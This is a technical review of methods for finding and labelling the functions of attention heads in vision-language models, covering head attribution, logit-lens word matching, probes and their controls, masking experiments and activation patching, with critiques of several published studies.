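| Intact heads | Share of runs | Actual logit | Predicted logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 56.25% | 0 | 0.06 |
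| A only | 18.75% | 1 | 0.81 |
| B only | 18.75% | 1 | 0.81 |
| both | 6.25% | 1 | 1.56 |

Ablating A alone has no effect, but A's coefficient is 0.75. If only 12.5% of the heads were ablated in each run, the coefficient would be 0.125, because B would nearly always be intact and compensate for A. Kim and colleagues likewise found that the method worked better when they ablated more than half of the heads.

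However, the coefficients describe a badly damaged model. In the example, the formula predicts 1.56 for the intact pair, when the true value is 1. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation it accounts for, is still 0.86, because both heads are rarely intact together. In the ten real models, the average $R^2$ on the held-out runs ranged from 0.77 for InternVL2.5-8B to 0.92 for InternVL2.5-1B. These values show that contributions roughly add up when three quarters of the heads are missing, but not that heads contribute independently in the intact model.

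Kim and colleagues also tested the ranking of heads directly. For faithfulness, they began with every head ablated and restored heads in order of their coefficients until the logit passed 0.8. For completeness, they counted how many of the top heads they had to ablate before the logit fell below 0.2. In the example, restoring A is enough for faithfulness, but completeness requires ablating both heads.

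On both tests, head attribution needed fewer heads than random selection, ranking by image attention, or ranking by the effect of ablating one head at a time. Completeness required many more heads than faithfulness, and the gap was wider in larger models, which suggests they have more redundant heads.

The most important heads were generally in the middle and later layers. Their coefficients did not correlate significantly with how much they attended to the image. One reason may be the visual attention sinks mentioned in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, which are image tokens that receive heavy attention but carry no content relevant to the task.

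### Similar objects, similar heads

For each photograph, the coefficients form a profile of the heads the model relies on. To compare these profiles, Kim and colleagues chose objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B had named correctly at least ten times, and used up to 15 photographs of each. On a t-SNE plot, photographs of the same object formed clusters even when the object's size and position varied. Objects from the same COCO super-category were usually close together too. The plots for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B showed similar grouping by super-category.

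This evidence is visual, and the researchers don't report how accurately the profiles predict the object. They also found that some heads contribute to nearly every image, while others contribute to only some. The second group must account for much of the clustering.

The clusters don't seem to depend on the image's visual style. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on 300 images from DomainNet, a dataset that includes photographs, sketches and clip art of the same objects. The profiles again grouped by object across the three styles.

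They also reworded the question in nine ways, such as "In one word, what is the primary focus of the photo?" The average cosine similarity to the original profiles was 0.95, where 1 means that the profiles are proportional. This is high, but heads that contribute to every image would also raise it, so we would need the similarity between photographs of different objects to interpret it.

To see what the top heads pass on, the researchers multiplied their outputs by the matrix that the model uses to score words, a method known as the logit lens. These are some of the highest-scoring words for four heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B that were among the top five for more than one of three example images:

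| Head | Dog | Boat | Doughnut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14, head 29 | Nature, Safari, species | fish, boat, water | chef, Toast |
| Layer 20, head 5 | dog, dogs | (not in the top five) | bread, cookies, pie |
| Layer 15, head 22 | dog, fetch, water | (not in the top five) | Baker, bread, pie |
| Layer 17, head 18 | (not in the top five) | boats, ships, vessels | cookies, round, drums |

Head 5 in layer 20 also passes on words for baked goods when the image shows a doughnut, so it would be wrong to label it a "dog head" or "animal head" from the dog image alone. A profile across many heads can therefore follow the object even if individual heads in it pass on words for several topics.

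Some of the words describe the scene rather than the answer. For the boat, head 12 in layer 18 gave "water", "ocean" and "sea". Kim and colleagues also applied the attribution method to image tokens and found that some tokens on the object and a few in the background contributed to the answer. This is modest evidence that heads carry information about the image's broader topic and not just the answer word, although information about water would also make "boat" a more likely answer.

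### Matching head outputs to words

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) compares a head's outputs with the vectors in the model's output matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. If the outputs are mostly combinations of the vectors for "red", "blue" and other colours, the head is a candidate for a colour label.

They find these combinations with simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing. "Simultaneous" means that it chooses one set of words for all the images together. At each step, it picks the word that best matches what is still unexplained:

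$$p = \arg\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_j \cdot r_i|$$

Here $d_j$ is the vector for word $j$ and $r_i$ is the unexplained part of the head's output on image $i$. The algorithm then recalculates the coefficients of all the words chosen so far to get the closest fit, and repeats, typically for 50 steps.

In a small example, the vector for "red" is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the vector for "blue" is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. A head outputs $(6, 0, 2)$ on one image and $(3, 4, 2)$ on another.

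| Step | Match with "red" | Match with "blue" | Word chosen | Left unexplained | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 3.6 + 5 = 8.6 | red | (0, 0, 2) and (0, 4, 2) | 65% |
| 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 3.2 = 3.2 | blue | (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 2) | 88% |

After step 1, the second image's output counts as 3 parts "red" plus a remainder. The refit in step 2 corrects this to 5 parts "blue" and no "red". The shares in the last column are fractions of squared length. The two outputs have a total squared length of 69, and the two words together account for 61 of it. A head with outputs $(1, 1, 6)$ and $(2, 0, 5)$ would score 9% with the same two words, so it would rank much lower as a colour head.

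Basile and colleagues find heads for a concept by restricting the vocabulary to a list of relevant words and ranking the heads by the share of variance explained. For images, they first average each head's outputs over the image patches.

This score measures how well a head's output fits a set of words, not how selective the head is. The published formulas don't subtract the head's average output, so if the code follows them, a head that wrote "red" for every image would also score highly. Multiplying all of a head's outputs by ten wouldn't change its score, although it would presumably change the head's effect on the model.

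### Editing about 1% of the heads

Basile and colleagues tested the selected heads by multiplying their outputs by −1. This is a stronger intervention than zero ablation, because a contribution of 2.0 along the direction for "red" becomes −2.0 instead of 0.

LLaVA-NeXT-7B and three other models classified images from six datasets, and the class names served as the word list. The table shows accuracy with eight heads flipped, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. Eight heads are about 0.5% of the total in LLaVA-NeXT-13B and 0.8% to 1% in the others.

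| Dataset | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Gemma3-12B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| RESISC45 (aerial and satellite images) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| DTD (textures) | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.57 |

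For comparison, they flipped ten random sets of eight other heads from the same layers. The median accuracy was between 0.92 and 1.01 times the original in every case. So editing a few selected heads can change accuracy a lot, as it did for LLaVA-NeXT-7B on traffic signs, but the effect varies widely by model and dataset.

With 32 heads, accuracy fell to 0.58 or less in all 24 combinations. However, this is 3% to 4% of the heads in the three smaller models, and in two of them random sets of that size also did considerable damage. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flipping 32 random heads lowered accuracy on traffic signs to 0.38 of its original level. (The selected heads lowered it to zero.)

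Answers had to match the class name exactly. If flipping these heads made a model write "woods" instead of "forest", the answer would count as wrong even though the model had recognised the image. Accuracy might therefore fall because the model can't write the required words.

### The heads that digits and traffic signs share

Basile and colleagues next compared the top 16 heads for each dataset in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. They measured overlap using Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 16 that share eight heads would have a similarity of 8/24, or 0.33.

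Related datasets shared more heads. The heads selected on MNIST and SVHN overlapped substantially, as did those selected on EuroSAT and RESISC45. Flipping heads selected on one dataset also reduced performance more on related datasets than on unrelated ones. Flipping those selected on MNIST or SVHN caused large drops on GTSRB, whose traffic signs include speed limits. Basile and colleagues conclude that certain heads contribute to recognising numbers in all three datasets.

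Handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs look very different, so these heads probably don't respond to a particular visual style. But all three datasets have number words or numerals in their class names. MNIST and SVHN have the same ten classes, so the algorithm searched for the same words for both, which would produce some overlap even if the heads had little to do with the images. EuroSAT and RESISC45 share class names too, including "forest" and "river".

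The loss on traffic signs is harder to explain in this way, because it is an effect on the model's answers. But the heads could be either recognising numerals in the image or helping to write them in the answer. Asking how many cups are on the kitchen table would help distinguish these, since the answer is a number but the photograph contains no numerals. If the digit heads also mattered for that question, "numeral recognition head" would be the wrong label.

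The classification prompt adds another difficulty because it lists all the possible class names. The list can't have affected which heads were selected, because selection relied on outputs at the image patches, which come before the question. But the edit applied to whole heads, including their outputs on the question and answer, so flipping a head could reduce accuracy by disrupting how the model processes the list of names.

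### Colour and number words in captions

Captioning avoids this problem because the prompt doesn't mention any of the words under study. Basile and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT-7B for one-sentence captions of Flickr30k photographs and counted the words for colours, sentiments and quantities. They selected heads for each group of words, then either flipped their outputs or multiplied them by 5. The figures below are relative to the unedited model:

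| Words | Count after flipping 16 heads | Caption quality | Count after amplifying 32 heads | Caption quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.18 | 0.91 | 2.44 | 0.89 |
| Sentiments | 0.10 | 0.98 | 4.57 | 0.88 |
| Quantities | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.61 | 0.90 |

The CIDEr score measures caption quality by similarity to captions written by people. Flipping 16 colour heads changed the caption "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" to "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Flipping random heads had no comparable effect on the number of colour words.

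The model could still describe the dog and the sweater, so the edit was fairly specific. It might have removed the model's information about the colour or just its tendency to mention it. Asking "Is the sweater the same colour as the ball?" after the same edit would be a better test of this than asking "What color is the sweater?", because the model would have to use the colour but only answer yes or no. The second question wouldn't settle the matter, since its answer also requires a colour word.

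The quantity examples suggest that the heads promote number words without improving the count. Amplifying the heads turned "Two men holding a large check" into a caption that began "Two Two men" and mentioned ten thousand dollars. In another caption, "Two women" became "Three people".

### Text labels for heads in CLIP

*DeAR* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels heads in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP receives no question and writes no answer, so the task is not question answering.

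The researchers examined the last four layers of a 12-layer CLIP image encoder. They used an existing method, TEXTSPAN, to rank phrases that describe each head's output. The phrases for head 10 in layer 12 included "Image with a red color" and "A charcoal gray color", while those for head 0 in the same layer included "Photo taken in Barcelona". The researchers then clustered the phrases by meaning into 12 concepts and kept colour, shape, texture, object and location.

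They then assigned each of a head's phrases to the nearest concept and calculated the concept entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{j} P(c_j)\log_2 P(c_j)$$

where $P(c_j)$ is the share of phrases assigned to concept $c_j$. If all ten of a head's phrases are about colour, its entropy is 0. With eight about colour and two about texture, it is 0.72, and with two for each of the five concepts, it is 2.32. Ma and colleagues call heads with low entropy attribute heads, those with high entropy generalization heads, and those in between mixed heads.

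They used these labels to decide which heads could interact with new trainable tokens when adapting CLIP to image classification. The combined score for familiar and new classes was 82.72%, compared with 80.93% when all heads could interact freely with the tokens and 80.68% when none could. The labels may be useful for this purpose, but a fairer test would compare them with the same labels shuffled randomly among the heads.

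### Topic, answer word or named object?

In decoder models, a head that seems to follow apples may respond to apples in the image, respond to the word "apple" in the question, or help to write the answer "apple". Kim and colleagues used a question that never names the object, which rules out a response to the word in the question. But they kept only photographs that the model had named correctly, so the answer was always the name of the main object. Their results therefore can't show whether a head responds to the object in the image or helps to write its name.

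The clustering by super-category also doesn't show whether heads follow the topic of the image or help to write the answer word. Dogs and cats have different answer words but similar profiles. Heads that follow the topic could produce this similarity, but so could heads that help to write the answer, because "dog" and "cat" probably have similar vectors in the output matrix.

Another of Kim and colleagues' results makes the answer word a serious possibility. They blocked image information from reaching each text token in turn, keeping only the heads needed for a faithfulness of 0.8. Very little of the information that mattered went to the question's words. It went to the last token before the answer and to the tokens that mark the start of the model's reply. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, three of these tokens were enough to preserve 97.7% of the logit. Heads that deliver information there are well placed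 to help write the answer. (Zhang and colleagues did find image information entering the question tokens, but GQA questions usually name an object, and this question doesn't.)

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence against fixed topics in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*. They placed random words on photographs and looked for heads whose outputs, decoded with the logit lens, gave a high probability to the printed word. When they replaced the outputs of the top 10% of these heads with their means, the four models they tested could no longer read the words. Removing the same number of random heads from late layers impaired their reading less.

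The top heads attend to objects as well as text, so "text-reading heads" is too narrow a label. In one cartoon image, two of the top heads in Qwen3-VL-2B attended to the subtitle when the model had to transcribe the text, to a mouse when the question was "What is the animal in this image?", and to a lifesaver when it was "What color is the lifesaver in this image?" When Feucht and colleagues forced the top heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers", and when they redirected the heads to a branch, it wrote "branch".

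In these heads, the question determines where the head attends, the image tokens there determine what it passes on, and the output favours a word for that content. The topic, the answer and the question each affect a different part of the computation, so such a head doesn't follow just one of them. But the attention example covers only two heads and one image, so it doesn't show how many heads work this way.

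Not all heads combine these steps. In *Counting Circuits*, largely separate groups of heads read the image and encode the answer. The task also matters. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found limited overlap between recognition and localisation heads, so a head's importance can't depend on the image's topic alone.

To separate the three explanations for a supposed "apple head", a researcher could vary them independently:

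| Image | Question | Apple in the image | "Apple" is the answer | "Apple" in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen table | What is to the left of the bowl? | yes | yes | no |
| Kitchen table | What color is the apple? | yes | no | yes |
| Kitchen table | How many cups are there? | yes | no | no |
| Street | Is there an apple? | no | no | yes |
| Street | Which fruit is cider made from? | no | yes | no |

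A head that follows the topic should behave similarly for all three kitchen questions and differently for the street. A head that helps write the answer should stand out on the first and last rows. A head that responds to the named object should stand out on the second and fourth. Because the questions also differ in type, the comparison needs many objects and several wordings. Editing the photograph to replace only the apple would be another check.

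Head attribution would be a poor measure for the cider question, because the model can answer it without the image. Blocking image information would barely change the logit, even if the head is essential for writing "apple". A better test would measure how much of the head's output lies along the direction for "apple" at the last position, and then ablate the whole head to see whether the answer changes.

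The models' mistakes offer an easier test that needs no new images or questions. When a model answers "cat" for an image of a dog, the topic of the image differs from the answer word. If the profile of important heads resembles the profile for correctly named dogs, the heads probably follow the image. If it resembles the profile for cats, the heads may follow the answer, or the model may have misperceived the dog from the start.

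## Can a classifier read a head's function from its output?

Basile and colleagues' method, which matches outputs to words, can only find roles that have a word list. With a probe, researchers can also look for a role such as "inference", which has no word list, because the probe learns whatever pattern in a head's output separates one category of question from the rest. Probes have been used to label heads in current decoder models as responsible for broad functions such as math reasoning and spatial perception.

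### Training a probe

For a single head, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on questions with known categories.
2. Record the head's output at chosen tokens, such as the main words of the answer.
3. Average these outputs to get one vector per question.
4. Train a small classifier to predict the category from the vector.
5. Score the head by the classifier's accuracy on new questions.

The simplest common classifier multiplies each entry of the vector $x$ by a learned weight and turns the total into a probability:

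$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x}}$$

Suppose a head outputs $(3, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$ on two colour questions, and $(1, 3)$ and $(0, 2)$ on two counting questions. With weights $\theta = (1, -1)$, the classifier assigns "colour" probabilities of 0.88, 0.73, 0.12 and 0.12, so it gets all four right. If the head's output were the same for both types, no weights could do better than chance.

Another option is to train one classifier on all the heads together and estimate how much each head contributes to the classifier's predictions. Each head then gets an importance score instead of an accuracy.

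### Decodable information need not be used

If a head copies the words "how many" to the answer position, a probe can identify counting questions perfectly even if later layers do not use the copied words.

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows. The model identified an arrow's direction correctly only 53.9% of the time, when chance was 50%. Yet probes could recover the direction from the model's hidden states, the running vectors to which heads add their outputs.

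The same study shows that information can remain decodable after the model's answers no longer depend on it. Yoshida and colleagues replaced the image-token vectors that encoded a node's shape with an average vector, then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing the same number of random image tokens. At the input to the language model, replacing the shape tokens lowered accuracy by 52.0 points more than replacing random ones. The difference was 10.4 points at layer 18 and zero at layer 35, although probe accuracy changed little between layers.

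*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* compares ranking individual heads by probe with ranking them by attention. In all four models tested, ablating heads that were in the probe's top 100 but not in the attention ranking's top 100 did about as little damage as ablating random heads.

### Three controls

*Shuffled labels* test how much a probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each distinct word a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same probes again:

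| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

They call the gap the probe's "selectivity", which is unrelated to a head's selectivity for a category. The two probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer can learn almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors represent parts of speech as such.

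Each word must keep the same random tag throughout, or memorising the tags wouldn't help on new sentences. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a simpler method, shuffling the labels across all examples, retraining, and averaging over ten repetitions. This gives a realistic chance level but doesn't measure memorisation of words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that even fixed random tags can mislead, because a probe can memorise them only if the vectors encode which word is present. A high score on random tags therefore reflects the vectors as well as the probe.

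*A words-only baseline* is a classifier that receives the text of the question and nothing from the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted a label derived from the models' training cutoff with 98.2% accuracy. Text features alone reached 94.0% to 95.2%, because the year mentioned in the question nearly determines the label.

*Held-out wordings* test whether the probe still works when the usual verbal cues are missing or misleading. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, applied this test to four text-only models. Their probes sorted requests into eight classes by what they require, such as outside information, a calculation or an action. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

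| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Word and word-pair frequencies | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Probes on the four models | 92.5% to 94.8% | 58.2% to 62.3% |

One misleading request said that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asked how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need for live data, but the request already contains the answer. The probes beat the word-based classifier on both ordinary and misleading requests, so they detected something beyond word frequencies. But they lost about a third of their accuracy on the misleading requests, and words alone were enough for most of their success on the ordinary ones. Choo and colleagues also note that they didn't test whether the models use the information the probes detected.

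### The CogVision dataset

*Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, by Jiang, Ma and colleagues, applies probes to multi-step visual questions. Jiang and colleagues sampled 2,000 questions from nine benchmarks. They gave GPT-4.1 each question with its correct answer and asked it to write out the reasoning, split that reasoning into subquestions, and tag each subquestion with one function. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) describes a similar study of text-only models.

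Three annotators checked that the steps made sense and that the functions fitted, and settled disagreements over functions together. A second model, o3, disagreed with 38.78% of GPT-4.1's answers to the subquestions, and a person decided between the two. The final dataset, CogVision, has 1,409 main questions and 5,744 subquestions:

| Function | What it covers | Subquestions |
|---|---|---|
| High-level visual reception | objects, patterns, scenes | 1,598 |
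| Language information extraction | understanding text or earlier context | 697 |
| Math reasoning | counting, arithmetic, comparison | 695 |
| Inference | conclusions not stated directly | 670 |
| Decision-making | choosing among alternatives | 565 |
| Language knowledge recall | facts that don't require the image | 526 |
| Visual knowledge recall | knowledge of how things look | 499 |
| Low-level visual reception | colour, shape, size | 493 |

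In one example, the main question is what type of cell an image shows. The first step describes the visible shapes (low-level visual reception). The second matches them to cell walls and nuclei (visual knowledge recall), and the third recalls how prokaryotic and eukaryotic cells differ (language knowledge recall). The last step picks an answer (decision-making).

### How sparse are the functional heads?

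Jiang and colleagues studied two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma. They gave each model every subquestion along with the earlier steps and their answers. Another language model chose the most informative words in the reply, such as "fire" and "hydrant", and the researchers averaged each head's output over these words. They trained a separate probe for each pair of head and function. They used only correct replies, with equal numbers of examples with and without the function, so chance accuracy is about 50%.

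In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads had an accuracy above 90% for any function. The share was about 2% each for high-level visual reception and math reasoning, and below 1% for each of the others. The other five models showed similar sparsity. How sparse the functions look depends on the threshold, because a head with 85% accuracy still carries a lot of information about the function.

Jiang and colleagues also appended the average output of all heads in the same layer to each probe's input, so part of the accuracy attributed to a head may come from the other heads.

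About 18% of the functional heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B served more than one function. If "functional" means the top 10% of heads for each function, as in the masking tests, then selecting heads independently at random for each of the eight functions would give an overlap of about 33%. The observed overlap would then be smaller than chance, which supports the claim that different functions rely on partly separate heads.

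### Masking the CogVision heads

To test the labels, Jiang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the top 10% of heads for a function by 0.001, which is almost the same as zero ablation. They also tried replacing the outputs with ones from subquestions of a different function, using either the mean or a random example. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with another language model judging the replies:

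| Function tested | Near zero | Mean from another function | Random example from another function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level visual reception | 6.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| High-level visual reception | 16.7% | 17.4% | 20.5% |
| Visual knowledge recall | 75.8% | 66.7% | 62.1% |
| Language information extraction | 63.0% | 35.2% | 35.8% |
| Language knowledge recall | 57.1% | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Math reasoning | 2.4% | 37.2% | 17.1% |
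| Inference | 0.0% | 3.8% | 14.3% |
| Decision-making | 3.1% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

Masking the same number of random heads lowered scores much less than masking functional heads in several cases. With random heads masked, the model still scored 71% on low-level visual reception, 66% on math reasoning, 85% on inference and 63% on decision-making. For visual knowledge recall and language information extraction, however, the effect of masking functional heads didn't differ significantly from that of masking random ones. Across the six models and eight functions, 11 of the 48 p-values were above 0.05.

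The mean and random replacements are harder to interpret because Jiang and colleagues report no results for random heads under either. The replacements also weren't neutral. For low-level visual questions, for example, they came from inference questions, so they carried signals from a different task.

Zeroing a tenth of the heads can also cause damage unrelated to the function. In one published example, masking the heads for language information made the model reply "Your answer here", a placeholder from the prompt. Other errors were more specific. With its math heads masked, a model listed three purple cylinders but counted two, then correctly added six.

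Random heads may be too lenient a comparison if the functional heads are concentrated in a few layers. Adding the layer average to the probe could contribute to this concentration, because it boosts every head in an informative layer. It did affect which heads the probes selected. On a measure of text similarity, Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept a math score of 85% when the researchers chose the math heads without the layer average, but only 2% when they included it.

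Jiang and colleagues also masked the heads on 200 questions from each of two existing benchmarks, high-level visual heads for OK-VQA and math heads for Clevr-Math:

| Model | OK-VQA before | OK-VQA after | Clevr-Math before | Clevr-Math after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54% | 7% | 94% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55% | 55% | 70% | 59% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46% | 44% | 20% | 29% |
| InternVL3-8B | 51% | 53% | 93% | 13% |
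| Gemma, smaller | 21% | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| Gemma, larger | 20% | 21% | 14% | 13% |

They describe this as a significant drop for all models, but accuracy fell in only seven of the 12 comparisons, and only three of those drops were large. Accuracy rose in three others. The heads clearly matter in some models, but the results don't support a general claim that a model needs its "math heads" for math.

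Better evidence comes from masking the heads for one function and testing another. In the pairs that Jiang and colleagues show, performance fell more when they masked the tested function's own heads, a difference that general damage can't easily explain. Strengthening the heads had a much smaller effect. The gain they highlight, from 88.54% to 91.67% on visual knowledge recall in InternVL3-8B, is three more correct answers out of 96.

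### Spatial heads in CogVSR

In *Attention in Space*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to spatial reasoning. Their dataset, CogVSR, splits 1,142 questions from four spatial benchmarks into 3,759 subquestions. The model o4-mini proposed the subquestions and their tags, and people checked them. A subquestion can have several tags. For example, "Where is the dog located relative to the horse?" is tagged as both spatial perception and high-level visual perception.

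Instead of training a probe for each head, they trained one neural network on all the heads' outputs. They then scored head $h$ for function $c$ by

$$I_h^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial x_h} \cdot x_h\right]$$

where $x_h$ is the head's output (with the layer average appended) and $\hat{y}_c$ is the network's score for the function. If a feature has the value 2 and each unit of it raises the score for "spatial perception" by 0.5, it contributes 1.

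This measures how much the classifier relies on a head, not how much the vision-language model does. If two heads carry the same information, the classifier may rely on only one of them. The classifier is also the type of probe that Hewitt and Liang warn about. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it compresses the output of each of the 784 heads to 64 numbers and feeds them all to 512 hidden units. This layer alone has about 26 million weights, trained on at most 2,969 subquestions. The classifier was 76% to 90% accurate on new subquestions, depending on the vision-language model, so it didn't only memorise. But without a comparison to a classifier trained on shuffled labels, we can't tell how much the ranking of heads depends on accidents of the training data.

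Ma and colleagues masked the highest-scoring heads and measured performance on spatial perception by text similarity:

| Model | Random heads masked | Spatial heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 56.8% | 34.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.9% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 70.4% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 82.1% | 68.3% |

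The drops are large and consistent, but the "random" column used for comparison may actually show scores for the intact models. The reported score for InternVL3-2B is 56.82% both with random heads masked and with the model intact, and for Llama-3.2-90B-Vision it is 82.07% in both cases. Masking random heads would rarely leave a score unchanged to the second decimal place.

Masking the spatial heads also reduced accuracy on all four source benchmarks. On VSR, where the model judges whether a statement about an image is true or false, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 62.47% to 21.76%. A model that had lost only its spatial perception should still get about half right by guessing, so this score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, or that the masking pushed it systematically toward wrong ones.

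In a third experiment, the researchers tried to "activate" spatial heads by marking objects in the image with boxes and masks. Accuracy on spatial perception rose from 61.37% to 71.82% in InternVL3-2B, and more heads passed the threshold for spatial functions. However, the prompt for generating the boxes included the correct answer and asked for the objects mentioned in it. When the answer is an object, a box around it is a strong hint, so the gain may not come from better use of spatial heads.

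### Function tags compared with question types

The older question types describe what a question asks for, while function tags describe the mental operation that someone would need to answer it. Applying the published definitions to the kitchen photograph gives:

| Question | TDIUC | CogVision | CogVSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the apple? | colour | low-level visual reception | low-level visual perception |
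| How many cups are there? | counting | math reasoning or low-level visual reception | math reasoning or high-level visual perception |
| What is to the left of the bowl? | position | low-level or high-level visual reception | spatial perception and high-level visual perception |

The tags can separate steps that a single question type combines, but they are less reproducible. One CogVision definition of low-level visual reception includes "number", although counting also belongs to math reasoning. In CogVSR, "How many blocks in row 1 contain a rabbit?" is high-level visual perception, but counting the planes to the left of a car is math reasoning. TDIUC's rules would put both under counting. One advantage of this inconsistency is that a probe can't identify CogVSR's math questions from the words "how many" alone.

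A tag also describes how GPT-4.1 or an annotator would solve the problem, and the model under study may solve it differently. It might recognise a plant cell from similar training images without recalling any definition, but the step would still be tagged "language knowledge recall".

*Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2026) trains probes on Qwen3-VL-4B's attention for simpler categories (colour, shape and counting questions), but it averages over the heads in each layer first, so the probes can't label individual heads.

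### Could the probes succeed from wording alone?

Neither study reports a words-only baseline or a test with shuffled labels. Jiang and colleagues compared the lengths of subquestions and the words in them, using histograms and word clouds, and concluded that the functions don't differ systematically in surface form. But subquestions of similar length can still contain words that reveal their function, and a word cloud doesn't measure how well words predict the function. Training a classifier on the subquestions would test this directly.

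The baseline should also include the answer, because the probes use each head's output at the words of the model's reply. Math answers are often numbers, and answers about low-level features often name colours or shapes. In both of CogVision's printed examples, the decision-making answer begins with "B:". A head that helps write numbers or option letters could therefore look like a math or decision-making head.

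A probe might also use position as a cue, detecting only a late step, because decision-making usually comes last, after a prompt full of earlier steps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this in text-only models by giving all states at the same position the same random label, so that a control probe can succeed only by detecting the position. This control is especially relevant because Jiang and colleagues found that head scores changed noticeably when they removed the main question or the earlier steps from the prompt.

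The masking tests partly address the objection. If the probes had found only traces of wording that the model ignores, masking the selected heads should have done no more harm than masking random ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, masking them did far more harm for several functions, so at least some of the heads matter.

A head can respond to a question's wording and still affect the model's answers. Suppose a head detects "how many" and makes the model reply with a number. A probe would label it a math head, and masking it would hurt performance on counting questions. That would appear to confirm the label, even though the head never counts anything.

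Changing the wording and the task separately could show whether a head is involved in counting or only detects the words "how many". A researcher could train the probe on "How many cups are there?" and "What color is the apple?", then test it on "Count the cups" and "Name the apple's color". The researcher could also test it on "How many people does the jet seat?", which starts with "how many" but doesn't require counting. Masking a true counting head should affect the answer to "Count the cups" much more than the answer to the jet question, while masking a head that only detects "how many" should affect the jet question more.

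## What do swapped activations and edited images show?

Activation patching is a narrower test than masking, which removes everything a head does at once. A researcher keeps the question fixed, changes one thing in the image, and copies a head's output from the run on one image into the run on the other to see how much the answer changes.

### The recovery formula

Suppose we ask "What color is the apple?" about two versions of the kitchen photograph, the original with its red apple and an edited copy in which the apple is green. Researchers call the original the clean input and the altered version the corrupted input. The test has three runs:

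1. Run the model on the clean image and store the output of every head.
2. Run the model on the corrupted image.
3. Run it on the corrupted image again, but replace one head's output with the stored one.

In each run, let $D$ be the logit of "red" minus the logit of "green". The recovery score is

$$r = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $D$ is 4 for the clean image, −2 for the corrupted one and 1 after patching, then $r = (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5$. Patching the head restored half the difference between the two runs. A score of 0 means the patch did not change $D$, and 1 means it restored the clean value. Scores below 0 and above 1 are also possible.

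In this example the model answers "red" again because $D$ is now positive. Any recovery above one third would produce the same answer, so counting only changed answers does not distinguish a recovery of 0.4 from one of 0.9.

Taking the difference between two answers' scores cancels anything that raises both equally. Suppose a head responds to colour questions by raising the scores of "red" and "green" by 3 each. It does this for both images, so patching it gives a recovery of 0, even though ablating it might ruin the answer. Patching between two images therefore finds heads that carry the property that differs between the images, but misses heads that respond only to the question type. A comparison across question types is most likely to pick out those missed heads.

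### Restoring and damaging

The three runs above restore a head in a corrupted run. A researcher can also do the reverse and put a corrupted output into a clean run. The two tests can disagree, depending on how the heads work together:

| How the answer depends on two heads | Restore one head in the corrupted run | Damage one head in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | full recovery | no change |
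| Both heads are necessary | no recovery | answer lost |

Two heads that both bring in the apple's colour would fit the first row. A head that finds the apple and a head that reads its colour would fit the second. (Head attribution deals with the first case by ablating many heads at once.)

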